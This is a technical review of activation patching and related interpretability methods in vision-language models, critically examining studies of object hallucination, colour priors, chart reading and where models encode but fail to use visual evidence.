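A researcher might use two photographs of the same dinner table, one with a fork beside the plate and one without, and ask the model "Is there a fork in the image?" In the clean run, the model receives the photograph with the fork and answers "Yes", and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it receives the photograph without the fork and answers "No". The patched run uses the photograph without the fork again, but the researcher replaces the output of one component, such as a single attention head, with its saved output from the clean run. If the answer moves towards "Yes", that component's output differs between the two photographs in a way that affects the answer.

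The usual measure is the logit difference,

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{correct answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{incorrect answer})$$

where "correct" means correct for the clean photograph. It is "Yes" in all three runs, even though "No" is the right answer when there is no fork. Two quantities follow from it:

$$\text{total effect} = \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}} \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}$$

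Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and +1 in the patched run. The total effect is 4 and the indirect effect is 2, so patching the component restores half of what the corruption removed. It also changes the answer back to that of the clean run, because the difference is positive again.

This doesn't mean that the component holds half of the information about the fork. If one head passes the information to a later head, restoring either may bring back most of the answer, so the scores of all components can add up to far more than 100%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a late component's saved output already reflects clean versions of everything before it. A high score for a late layer may therefore show only that the information passed through it.

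### Noise or a matched photograph

When there is no second photograph, researchers often corrupt the first with random noise. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, adds noise of three standard deviations to every visual token, which reduces accuracy to chance. The noise removes the plate, the table and everything else along with the fork. A patching score reflects whatever differs between the two runs, so with noise it reflects far more than the fork.

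In text-only models, the choice of corruption changes which components look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared noise with word swaps in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 small had found heads that attend to the right name and copy it. On 500 clean sentences, these heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked as before and copied "John" instead. When they added noise to that word, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

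Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide these copying heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 after noise. This is probably because training adjusts a model's layers only for the kinds of vectors that real inputs produce. With heavy noise, an attention head compares its queries with keys unlike any in training, so its attention weights may follow no useful pattern, and its output affects every later layer. Restoring one component leaves the rest of the network in this abnormal state, so a low score may mean only that later layers could not use the restored signal.

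Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. When they looked for the layers that recall facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swaps did, but swaps gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks. They recommend swaps wherever possible.

A similar comparison in a vision-language model showed an even larger contrast. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name objects and replaced the hidden states of the question's words, at all layers, with those from a run on another image. When the current image showed a different object, the model named the object from the other run in 0% of cases for drawn shapes and 3% for photographs. When they replaced the current image with noise, the same kind of patch produced the right answer in 100% of cases for shapes and 82% for photographs.

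Both results can be true because the experiments test different things. The question's words hold enough information to name the object, but the model normally takes the answer from the visual tokens and relies on the words only if those tokens are useless. For questions about the position of one object relative to another, however, the model followed the patched words even with two real images, in 98% of cases for shapes and 91% for photographs. A study that used only noise would not have shown this difference between tasks.

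### Which tokens and components to patch

The choice of which visual tokens to patch matters as much as the choice of corruption. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, made 500 pairs of bar charts in which one bar differed in height by a single tick. Patching the visual tokens around the top of the bar, where the charts differed, restored 78% of the original preference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 94% in InternVL3.5-8B. Patching the tokens covering the rest of the bar restored 33% and 49%, even though that region looked the same in both charts. The vision encoder had probably mixed information between neighbouring image patches, and some tokens may cover part of both regions.

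Patching a single visual token may do little, because its neighbours still carry the corrupted content. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) instead replaces the hidden states of the whole sequence, because visual information is spread over hundreds of tokens. But if both runs use the same question and the image enters only at the input, replacing every position after one layer gives the later layers exactly what they received in the clean run. The first token of the answer must then match the clean run, whichever layer the researcher picks. Patching only the last position avoids this problem, but researchers disagree about how much it can reveal.

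A patch can also replace a layer's whole hidden state, the output of its MLP or the output of one head. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces and moving to smaller ones. Starting with single heads can mislead, as *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) found for questions about direction. Several heads in the language backbone had a clear influence, while those in the vision encoder all scored low. Patching whole layers showed that the encoder did matter, but its information was probably spread over too many heads for any one to restore the answer.

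In Zhang and Nanda's tests, the highest effect from patching several adjacent layers together was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects from patching the same layers one at a time. A strong result for a group of five layers therefore doesn't mean that the middle one is important.

### Restoring an answer or breaking it

The procedure so far restores clean activations in a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the answer back. Researchers can also insert corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. Suppose two heads each carry information about the fork and the model needs only one of them (an OR gate). Restoring either head brings back "Yes", but corrupting only one changes nothing because the other still works. If the model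 needs both heads (an AND gate), restoring only one does not bring back "Yes", but corrupting one is enough to lose it.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses an image of an object in an unusual colour. It keeps the image fixed and changes the prompt, so that the answer should be the colour in the picture in one run and the object's usual colour in the other. It then patches activations between the runs in both directions. Because the image is the same, the patches trace which source of information the model uses, rather than how it recognises the colour.

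### Probability or logit difference

Some studies measure the probability of the correct answer instead of the logit difference. Probability exaggerates effects near the point where two answers are equally likely. If "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates, a component that raises the logit difference from −1 to +1 increases the probability of "Yes" by 46 percentage points, from 27% to 73%. An equal rise in the logit difference, from −5 to −3, adds only 4 percentage points.

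Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also hide components that suppress the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Probability missed one of the two heads known to suppress the correct name, while the logit difference detected both.

The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model can push both logits closer together. In the fork example, a rise from −1 to 0 would count as restoring a quarter of the answer, even if the model had become unable to choose. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's score separately. For answers longer than one token, such as the values in the bar charts, Niu and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, since 35 and 38 may begin with the same token.

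### The first experiments on images

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) made an early adaptation of the method for BLIP, a model that answers in one word. BLIP's question encoder takes in the image through cross-attention, and a separate decoder writes the answer. The researchers added random noise to the vectors of all 577 image patches, then restored the state of a single token at a single layer, one combination at a time. They tested this on 200 questions about colour, a type that BLIP answered correctly 80% of the time.

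Only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder had much effect. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may not use the image until the end, or that the final layers may override what earlier ones contribute. The set-up could also produce this pattern. The encoder takes in the image at several layers, so a state restored early mixes with the noisy image again before it reaches the output. Palit and colleagues tried a range of noise levels and chose one that made restoration neither trivial nor impossible, but they say the role of the noise level remains unclear.

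A year later, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) replaced the noise with pairs of real photographs that differ in one labelled respect, in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*. One pair shows a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass, and the model has to choose between them. Other pairs vary the state of an object or the emotion on a face. For each of three datasets, they used 500 questions that BLIP answered correctly, and they put the right option first in half of them. With these pairs, early and middle MLP layers in BLIP had clear effects, whereas noise again showed clear effects only in the last. They take this as a sign that the pairs are more reliable, partly because middle layers also matter in text-only models. This is reasonable, but nobody knows independently which of BLIP's layers should matter.

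They then patched individual heads and looked for those with an effect at least two standard deviations above average on every dataset. Three cross-attention heads in BLIP met this standard:

- A head in layer 3 attends to the part of the image that a word names. Given an emotion, it attends to the mouth.
- A head in layer 5 mostly does the reverse and attends away from the named object.
- A head in layer 0 reduces attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise receive a great deal of it. It mattered when the researchers changed the text, but not when they changed the image.

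In LLaVA-1.5-7B, all the heads that mattered for both image and text were of this last kind. Patching them had a much larger effect at the marker that opens the model's turn (up to 0.4 logits) than at the word for the correct answer (at most 0.016).

Patching shows that these heads affect the answer, but the descriptions of what they do come from attention maps, which are weaker evidence. The photographs in a pair also differ in background, so a head could respond to something other than the animal. The results describe correct answers, which were a minority on some tasks. For example, BLIP got only 16% of questions like the puppy-and-goat one right under strict scoring.

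### Agreeing with false statements

Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, applied patching to models' tendency to agree with statements that the image plainly contradicts, such as "The couch is above the teddy bear". The generative models LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat accepted 78% and 75% of these statements. The rates for CLIP and SigLIP, contrastive models that score how well an image matches a text, were 12% and 8%. The comparison is uneven because the generative models had to judge a single statement as true or false, while the contrastive models only had to score one text above another.

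Thube ran 420 patching trials. In the LLaVA trials, each patch copied activations from a run where the model rejected an absurd statement about an image into a run where it accepted one about the same image. This corrected about 23% of the errors. Patching attention layers worked better than patching MLP layers, and a few heads accounted for most of the corrections. In CLIP, patching single heads did little, but patching the final steps that produce the image's overall vector raised its cosine similarity to the correct text by about 0.05 to 0.07.

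The experiments don't establish Thube's conclusion that the failure arises where LLaVA combines text and vision, but at the final stage in CLIP. Both of LLaVA's runs used the same image, so the patches traced a difference between statements or between responses, and may have carried over only the response "FALSE". Patching from an unrelated statement that also got the response "FALSE" would test this. CLIP compares its final vector with the text, so replacing that vector is bound to have a direct effect.

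It is also unclear where in LLaVA the largest effects occur. The paper attributes them to "mid-to-late cross-attention layers", but LLaVA has no cross-attention, and the layers the paper singles out, 7 and 8, come early in a backbone of 32. Thube suspects that training models to be agreeable causes the bias. Testing this would require comparing a model before and after that training.

### Tracing an object and reinjecting it

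Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, used patching to design a remedy for hallucination. They took 500 MSCOCO photographs, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat about objects that were present, and added noise to the whole image. They then restored attention outputs, MLP outputs or hidden states, one layer at a time, for seven groups of tokens, including the visual tokens of the object, its name in the question and the last token. Their score is the share of the lost probability of "yes" that the patch recovers:

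$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Restoring hidden states worked best at the visual tokens in layers 0 to 10 and at the last token in layers 18 to 31. In the layers between, the attention output at the last token had a strong effect, and attention from that token to the object rose sharply around layer 15. The researchers infer that the middle layers gather information about the object and move it to the position where the answer begins.

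The late effect at the last token is partly due to the architecture, since the final hidden state there determines the answer. The study also corrupts inputs with noise and measures effects by probability, and "yes" was always the correct answer, so a component that favours "yes" whatever the image shows could score well. Salazar and colleagues cite this study in warning that corrupted images can activate a route the model doesn't normally use.

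The remedy, called Intermediate Representation Injection, adds the last token's most influential middle-layer outputs to later layers while the model is answering. For attention, the new output of layer $l$ is

$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \lambda_a \sum_{k<l} RR_k \, a^{(k)}$$

where $a^{(k)}$ is the output of an earlier source layer, $RR_k$ its recovery score and $\lambda_a$ a strength that the researchers tune for each model. The sum covers the three layers with the highest scores. If one of them has a score of 0.5 and $\lambda_a$ is 0.26, the method adds 13% of that layer's output. It then rescales the result to its original length, and treats MLP outputs in the same way. The model needs no retraining and runs at almost the same speed.

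On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.2%. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that it answered "yes" to about 44% of questions both before and after, so the gain did not come from a shift towards "no". The share of its long captions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.8% to 34.6%, although the captions were slightly longer and mentioned slightly more of the objects present. Two newer models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, gained less on POPE (0.6 and 1.0 points). The share of their captions with a hallucination still fell, from 24.8% to 14.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 37.2% to 30.7% for InternVL2-8B.

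These gains support only part of the explanation. When Li, Ye and colleagues injected only into LLaVA's first ten layers, accuracy was 78.5%, slightly worse than with no injection. When they injected only into the last ten, it was 80.4%. Both results fit the idea that the middle layers matter. But injecting only attention outputs gave 84.9% and injecting only MLP outputs gave 85.1%, and both scores were within seven questions out of 3,000 of the full method's. Removing the weighting by recovery scores lowered accuracy by less than one point. The remedy therefore depends much more on the range of layers than on the measurements from patching.

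## Does the model use the correct answer it encodes?

A model that answers "yellow" when shown a blue banana may have failed to encode the blue, or it may have encoded the blue and still given the wrong answer. Fixing the first fault requires a better vision encoder, while fixing the second requires changing how the language backbone uses what it receives. Two studies from 2026 conclude that the second fault is common. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh et al.) tested ten models on pictures of objects in altered colours, and *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang) examined the errors of three models on POPE. Both found signs of the right answer inside models that gave the wrong one, but several of their experiments could have produced the same results even if their conclusions were wrong.

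### Blue bananas

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, each matched with a picture of the same object in its usual colour, and asked questions such as "What color is the banana?" They applied the logit lens to the last token of the question at every layer. For a blue banana, they compared the logits for "blue" and "yellow", and counted the answer as correct if "blue" had the higher logit after the final layer.

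In the seven smaller models, "blue" took a stable lead at an average depth of between 36% of the layers (DeepSeek-Janus) and 71% (Qwen2-VL). It was ahead at the end in 58% of cases in InternVL2 and 96% in LLaVA-OneVision. Larger versions of the weaker models did better, with InternVL2 rising from 58% to 87% between 8 and 26 billion parameters and Qwen2-VL from 75% to 96% between 7 and 72 billion. *Bigger Is Not Better* reports the opposite trend, with larger models relying more on language priors across six model families and three tests with altered images. The effect of size therefore seems to depend on the models and the test.

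If wrong answers came from weak encoding, the hidden states behind them should carry less information about the altered colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance between the hidden states for the blue banana and the yellow one, at a layer before "blue" becomes the leading answer. Across the ten models, the average distance for right answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for wrong answers. Six models showed no significant difference, and in three of the other four the distance was larger for wrong answers.

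They also trained linear probes on the hidden states of the seven smaller models. A tenth of the way through the network, the probes already had an AUROC of 0.865 to 1.00, and their average confidence differed by only about 0.02 between right and wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the models encode the colour and then fail at "arbitration", the step that settles a conflict between the image and the prior.

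As further support, they report that the gap between the two logits at the final layer has a rank correlation of 0.847 with success across the seven models, compared with 0.198 for the distance between hidden states. The first correlation follows almost directly from the definitions, because a success is a case where the final gap is positive. A model with a larger average gap will therefore nearly always have more successes. The second is hard to interpret because the models' hidden states differ greatly in size. The average distance was 179 in DeepSeek-Janus and 4 in LLaVA-Next, which need not mean that DeepSeek-Janus encodes colour better.

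Comparing right and wrong answers within a model is more useful, but it also has two weaknesses. The first is that the probes may not detect the colour. Their scores are consistent with a two-way choice, perhaps between altered and ordinary pictures, which a probe could make from traces of the recolouring without any information about which colour the banana is. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would give a more targeted test.

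The other weakness is that some of the "wrong answers" were probably right. By the logit comparison, InternVL2 failed on about 42% of the pictures. In a later experiment on 293 of them, which measured accuracy directly, it got 83.6% right. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the colour words ranked only between 69th and 559th among possible next tokens, so these models were about to write something else, perhaps "The". A narrow lead for "yellow" at that point does not necessarily determine which colour the model writes a few words later. If many supposed failures ended with the correct colour, we would expect their hidden states to look like those of the successes.

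### Patching image tokens and text tokens

To test whether the hidden states affect the answer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of the models on 100 altered pictures each. They took hidden states from the run on the yellow banana and inserted them into the run on the blue one, at a layer chosen from the lens analysis. The table shows how often the answer changed from the colour in the picture to the usual colour.

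| Positions patched | Answers changed to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 0–1% |
| All tokens | 60–84% |
| Visual tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |

The result for all tokens shows little, because replacing every position makes the model repeat the first token of its answer to the yellow banana. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* similarly found that replacing the vision encoder's final output where it enters the language backbone recovered 98% to 100% of the other run's answer.

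The 60% to 84% therefore mainly measures how often a model gives the picture's colour for one image and the usual colour for the other. Patching any other layer should give a similar figure, so the result cannot confirm that the model resolves the conflict at the chosen layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also stress that no answer changed from "yellow" to "blue", but this is expected because the inserted states come from a picture of a yellow banana, for which the image and the prior both favour "yellow".

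Patching the visual tokens and text tokens separately is more informative, because each patch leaves part of the original run in place. Replacing only the visual tokens left the question's tokens with any information they already contained about the blue banana, yet in most models it changed the answer almost as often as a full patch did. This means that at the patched layer, the information that decides the colour was still mainly in the visual tokens, and later layers had not yet used it.

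In Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, patching the visual tokens alone produced only 70% and 81% as many changes as the full patch. "Blue" also took the lead later in these two models than in the others, so the researchers may have patched them after some of the colour information had moved into the text tokens. That would explain the difference without the architectural cause that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest.

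Text tokens may still hold information about the image despite their near-zero result. The blue banana's visual tokens are still in place, so later layers can read the colour from them again and override the patched text. This fits the noise experiment by Salazar and colleagues, in which patched text tokens supplied the answer once the image was useless.

The 0% to 1% result for the last token is similarly limited, because it describes only the layers that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched. They take it as a sign that a standard method for text-only models fails on vision-language models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, they patched around layer 12 of 32, and Li, Ye and colleagues found that the last token's hidden state had its strongest effect in the same model from layer 18 onwards.

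All these patches turn a correct "blue" into a wrong "yellow". They show which tokens a correct answer depends on, but not why a model answers "yellow" without a patch. To test the arbitration account directly, researchers would have to start from the failures and find an intervention that restores the right colour.

### Steering towards the altered colour

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues came closest to this with steering. Using 200 examples, they subtracted the average hidden state for ordinary pictures from the average for altered ones. They added a multiple of the difference at every token position while the model answered questions about the other 293 pictures. In a second version, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a hidden state into many features. They raised the 50 features most associated with altered pictures and lowered the 50 most associated with ordinary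 ones.

| Model | Accuracy before | Average difference | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | 87.4% (6 corrected, 2 spoiled) | 88.1% (6 corrected, 0 spoiled) |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | 87.0% (16 corrected, 6 spoiled) | 87.4% (14 corrected, 3 spoiled) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | 91.8% (11 corrected, 1 spoiled) | 90.4% (8 corrected, 2 spoiled) |

The gains of 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points represent 4 to 11 of the 293 pictures. A split of 11 to 1 is unlikely to be luck, but a split of 6 to 2 could easily be. The gains are also the best results from five layers and several strengths, apparently chosen on the same pictures, which tends to inflate them.

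Steering worked better in early layers. In InternVL2, adding the average difference between altered and ordinary pictures gained 3.4 points at layer 3, 2.4 at layers 6 and 13, and almost nothing at layers 19 and 26. The researchers suggest that steering has to act before the conflict between image and prior takes shape. But steering at layer 3 also strengthens the visual signal itself, which could explain the pattern at least as well. Any answers this corrects may have been wrong because the signal was too weak, which is the kind of fault the study argues against.

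It is also unclear what the added vector represents. It is an average over many objects, so it is unlikely to represent blue specifically and may mean something closer to "this object has an unusual colour". Adding such a vector could help the model on a test of altered objects but make it misreport ordinary ones. Testing the model with the vector on the unaltered pictures would show whether this happens.

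### The right answer in the middle layers

Zhang tested whether models encode the right answer when they answer questions about ordinary photographs incorrectly. The test used 200 wrong answers each from LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on POPE's adversarial split. Zhang counted the right answer as encoded if the logit lens ranked it first in at least one middle layer (layers 12 to 24 in LLaVA, 10 to 21 in Qwen and 6 to 26 in InternVL3). By this measure, the right answer was encoded in 74.5% of LLaVA's errors, 91.0% of Qwen's and 68.5% of InternVL3's.

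These rates are less striking for yes/no questions than they would be for questions about colours or names. If the middle layers favoured "yes" for every photograph, they would match the right answer whenever the model wrongly answered "no". Zhang's breakdown suggests that this happens, since the middle layers matched the right answer in 95% to 100% of cases where the model wrongly answered "no" but in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes".

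In LLaVA, middle layers that always favoured "yes" would explain nearly the whole result. Of the model's 200 errors, 148 were wrong "no" answers and 52 were wrong "yes" answers, so such layers would match the truth in 148 cases, or 74.0%. The reported rate is 74.5%.

The results for the other two models are less clear because the paper's figures conflict. In the run that Zhang used to test interventions, 24 of Qwen's 42 wrong "yes" answers and 56 of InternVL3's 111 had a middle layer that ranked "no" first, far more than 5%. A constant "yes" can't explain those cases. But an answer passes the test if just one of up to 21 layers ranks "no" first, so a model whose reading varies between "yes" and "no" would pass whatever the photograph showed. Comparing the middle layers' readings for present and absent objects, across right and wrong answers, would show whether the readings depend on the image.

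Errors in POPE's labels add to the doubt. When Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels and removed ambiguous questions, the number of wrong "no" answers fell by more than half in all 17 models they tested, including from 119 to 26 for InternVL2.5-8B. They did not test Zhang's three models, but if the same holds there, many of the supposed errors were correct or debatable answers. In those cases, the "true answer" in the middle layers would be a wrong label that happens to match a lean towards "yes".

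### A patching test that could hardly succeed

Zhang then used activation patching to test whether the middle-layer signal influences the answer. Each trial paired a question the model got wrong with a donor question it got right, and copied the hidden state at one position from the donor run into the run for the question it got wrong. This corrected the answer in 0 of 50 pairs in LLaVA, 0 of 44 in Qwen, and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3 for any combination of layer and position. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer is not causally active, although 0 of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

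A bigger problem is that Zhang required the donor question to have the opposite true answer. Suppose a photograph contains a fork and the model wrongly answers "No", with "Yes" one logit behind. The donor must then be a question the model correctly answered "No", such as one about an absent bench. Suppose "Yes" was three logits behind there. If the copied state fully determines the answer, "Yes" will now be three logits behind. If the copied state has no influence, "Yes" will stay one logit behind. The model answers "No" in both cases, so the trial fails either way and cannot show whether the copied state affects the answer.

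Zhang chose opposite answers because a donor whose true answer is "Yes" might simply transfer its own "Yes" to the other run, which would not be evidence about the fork. But even that would show that the state at this layer and position affects the output. Measuring the change in the logit difference would also help, because a count of changed answers would miss an influence that lowers the difference from −1 to −3. As another precaution, *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* makes each answer the clean run's answer equally often, so that patching doesn't pick out heads that merely favour one of them.

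The two studies also patched different positions. Zhang patched the first token of the sequence, the last visual token or the last text token, one at a time, and found no effect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed most answers only when they patched all the visual tokens together, which Zhang never did. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, since Zhang's test would have missed most effects.

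Zhang also patched single attention heads and reports no changed answers in 12,600 trials on Qwen. The size of this search is uncertain because the stated dimensions (21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs) multiply to 100,800. In an appendix, Zhang repeats that no answers changed, then immediately reports one change out of 50 for one combination.

### One exceptional head

Patching head 2 of layer 20 in InternVL3 changed 13 of 50 wrong answers to right ones. Zhang repeated the test on 50 new pairs and added four controls.

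| Patch | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 2, output from the donor run | 16 of 50 |
| Same head, random noise of the same size | 7 of 50 |
| Same head, output set to zero | 5 of 50 |
| Layer 20, head 3 | 0 of 50 |
| Layer 19, head 2 | 3 of 50 |

The new pairs make it unlikely that the head stood out by chance in a large search, and the controls show that its neighbours have much less effect. It is unclear what the head does. The head gives 96% of its attention to its own position and 0.3% to the visual tokens, and when Zhang converted its output to token scores, "yes" and "no" never appeared among the top five.

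The donor's answer can't explain the corrections, because it was the opposite of the right one. Replacing the head's output with noise or zeros also corrected some answers, so part of the effect may come from removing a contribution that had pushed the model towards its mistake. The difference between the donor's output and noise was borderline (p = 0.056). The head clearly influences some answers, but there is no evidence that it carries the middle layers' answer to the output.

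### Three classes of error

Zhang sorts errors with two tests: whether a middle layer ranked the true answer first, and whether the wrong answer was the one the model tends to favour. According to the paper, LLaVA favours "yes", and Qwen and InternVL3 favour "no". The classes are:

- **Prior-Override**: the model gave its favoured answer, whatever the middle layers contained.
- **Encoded-but-Disconnected**: the model gave the other answer, although a middle layer ranked the true one first.
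- **Perception Failure**: the model gave the other answer, and no middle layer ranked the true one first.

The table divides the 200 errors of each model by the answer that the model gave.

| Model | Wrong "no" answers | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 148 Encoded-but-Disconnected | 52 Prior-Override |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 158 Prior-Override | 18 Encoded-but-Disconnected, 24 Perception Failure |
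| InternVL3-8B | 84 Prior-Override | 16 Encoded-but-Disconnected, 100 Perception Failure |

The class of an error depends heavily on which answer the model is assumed to favour. If the middle layers rank "yes" first and the model wrongly answers "no", the error is classed as Encoded-but-Disconnected in LLaVA but Prior-Override in Qwen, although the two names suggest different mechanisms. LLaVA is also assumed to favour "yes", which is odd because nearly three quarters of its errors here were wrong "no" answers, and a model that favours "yes" should make most of its mistakes by answering "yes".

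Zhang argues that the classes are real because they respond to different interventions. For LLaVA, the intervention adds the token scores from layer 12 to the final scores:

$$\text{new logits} = \text{final logits} + \alpha \times \text{logits}_{12}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this corrected 122 of 142 Encoded-but-Disconnected errors and none of 51 Prior-Override errors. It also corrected 6 of 7 Perception Failures, which shouldn't happen if the middle layers lack the true answer in those cases. All three results would make sense if layer 12 scores "yes" above "no" regardless of the image. Adding its scores would then push every answer towards "yes", correcting wrong "no" answers among the Encoded-but-Disconnected errors and Perception Failures and leaving wrong "yes" answers unchanged.

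For Qwen and InternVL3, Zhang instead added a prompt instruction ending "When in doubt, say yes." The instruction corrected 31 of 158 Prior-Override errors in Qwen and 19 of 89 in InternVL3, but only 2 of the 153 errors in the other classes. Again, all the Prior-Override errors in these models were wrong "no" answers, and an instruction to say "yes" can hardly correct a wrong "yes".

Both interventions also require knowing in advance which answers are wrong and which class they belong to. If applied to every question, they would turn some correct "no" answers into errors, and Zhang reports that neither improves overall accuracy. The interventions show that models can be pushed towards "yes", which is consistent with the three proposed mechanisms but could also happen without them.

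### Two other ways to sort errors

Two studies from March 2026 also divide failures into stages, with different measurements. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Lie*, had four models describe the evidence in an image before answering. They measured uncertainty in the wording of the evidence, uncertainty between "yes" and "no" at the end, and "inferential conflict", which is how much the image still affects the answer once the evidence is written down:

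$$S = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image, evidence}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{evidence})$$

In one example, Idefics2 wrote that a motorcycle was parked in the picture and then answered "No". There was no motorcycle, so two mistakes produced a correct answer. A score combining the three measures detected hallucinations on POPE's adversarial questions with an average AUROC of 0.858. But a high conflict score doesn't always indicate a fault. If the written evidence leaves out a fork, the model is right to go back to the image to answer. The measures come from the model's output scores and written text, so they don't locate a failure inside the network.

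Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced photographs with a black image and asked nine open models the same 1,000 questions. They checked whether the black image made statements such as "The image is completely black" more likely, whether it changed the model's predictions, and whether the model still gave a definite answer. In 28.1% of cases, the model passed the first two checks but still invented an answer, a failure they call visual sycophancy. They reported 75.9% in an earlier version of the paper because they had counted many explicit refusals as invented answers. In the corrected version, they withdraw the claim that visual sycophancy dominates.

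Pixtral-12B fell into this class in 71.8% of cases, but Qwen3-VL-32B in only 0.9%. Linear probes distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model, but Hong and Quan note that this shows only that the model registers a missing image. It doesn't show that a model encodes the right answer when the image is there. The probes' scores also barely predicted which answers to the real photographs were correct (AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56).

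The three studies use similar words for different things, as their criteria for a failure of perception show.

| Study | What counts as a failure of perception |
|---|---|
| Zhang | The model errs against its favoured answer, and no middle layer ranks the true answer first |
| Xiong and colleagues | The model's wording is uncertain when it describes the evidence |
| Hong and Quan | A black image does not make statements about a missing image much more likely |

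A confident description of a fork that isn't there would pass the second test, and the third doesn't check the photograph. The shares of "perceptual" errors in these studies therefore estimate different quantities.

### How many errors arise after encoding?

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to estimate this share while allowing for probe errors. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 natural photographs. Their probe reads the visual tokens inside the object's outline. For a red traffic light, it checks how high the logit lens ranks "red" compared with other colours at each layer, and a second probe checks for the object itself. In these models the visual tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it, so their hidden states reflect only the image. This keeps the probe from reading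 the model's upcoming answer.

Combined, the two probes had an AUROC of 0.95 in LLaVA and 0.91 in Qwen. They detected the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can also report evidence that isn't there, Veikherman and colleagues derived a lower bound on the true share $\mu$:

$$\mu \geq 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing after added noise} \mid \text{error})}$$

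The noise covers the object and makes the evidence harder to encode. For LLaVA, the probe detected no evidence in 15.6% of errors, and the published bound implies that this rose to about 69% with noise. If the probe detects nothing at least that often when the evidence is truly missing, missing evidence can account for at most 15.6/69, or about 23%, of the errors. The published lower bounds on the share of errors in which the evidence was encoded are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

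This step depends on an assumption that may fail, because noise hides what the object is as well as its colour. In an ordinary photograph, the visual tokens may encode "fire engine" clearly and the colour poorly, and the lens might still rank "red" high because fire engines are usually red. The probe would then give a positive result for the colour more often than it does for a noisy object, and the true share of errors with encoded evidence could be below the bound.

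Veikherman and colleagues also tried to correct the wrong answers by increasing the attention from every text token to the visual tokens of the object in question, at all layers. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12% of those where it had not. The comparison supports their account better than the bounds do, because a probe that detected nothing relevant would be unlikely to predict which errors extra attention can fix. Still, about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, even though the researchers had directed the model's attention to the relevant object.

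One possible reason is that the backbone cannot easily translate what the visual tokens contain. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations well, and that models built on better-aligned components fail less often. If this misalignment causes errors and doesn't just correlate with them, the visual tokens could contain evidence in a form that a trained probe can read but the rest of the network uses poorly. Whether such an error is a failure of "perception" or of "use" would then depend partly on how those terms are defined.

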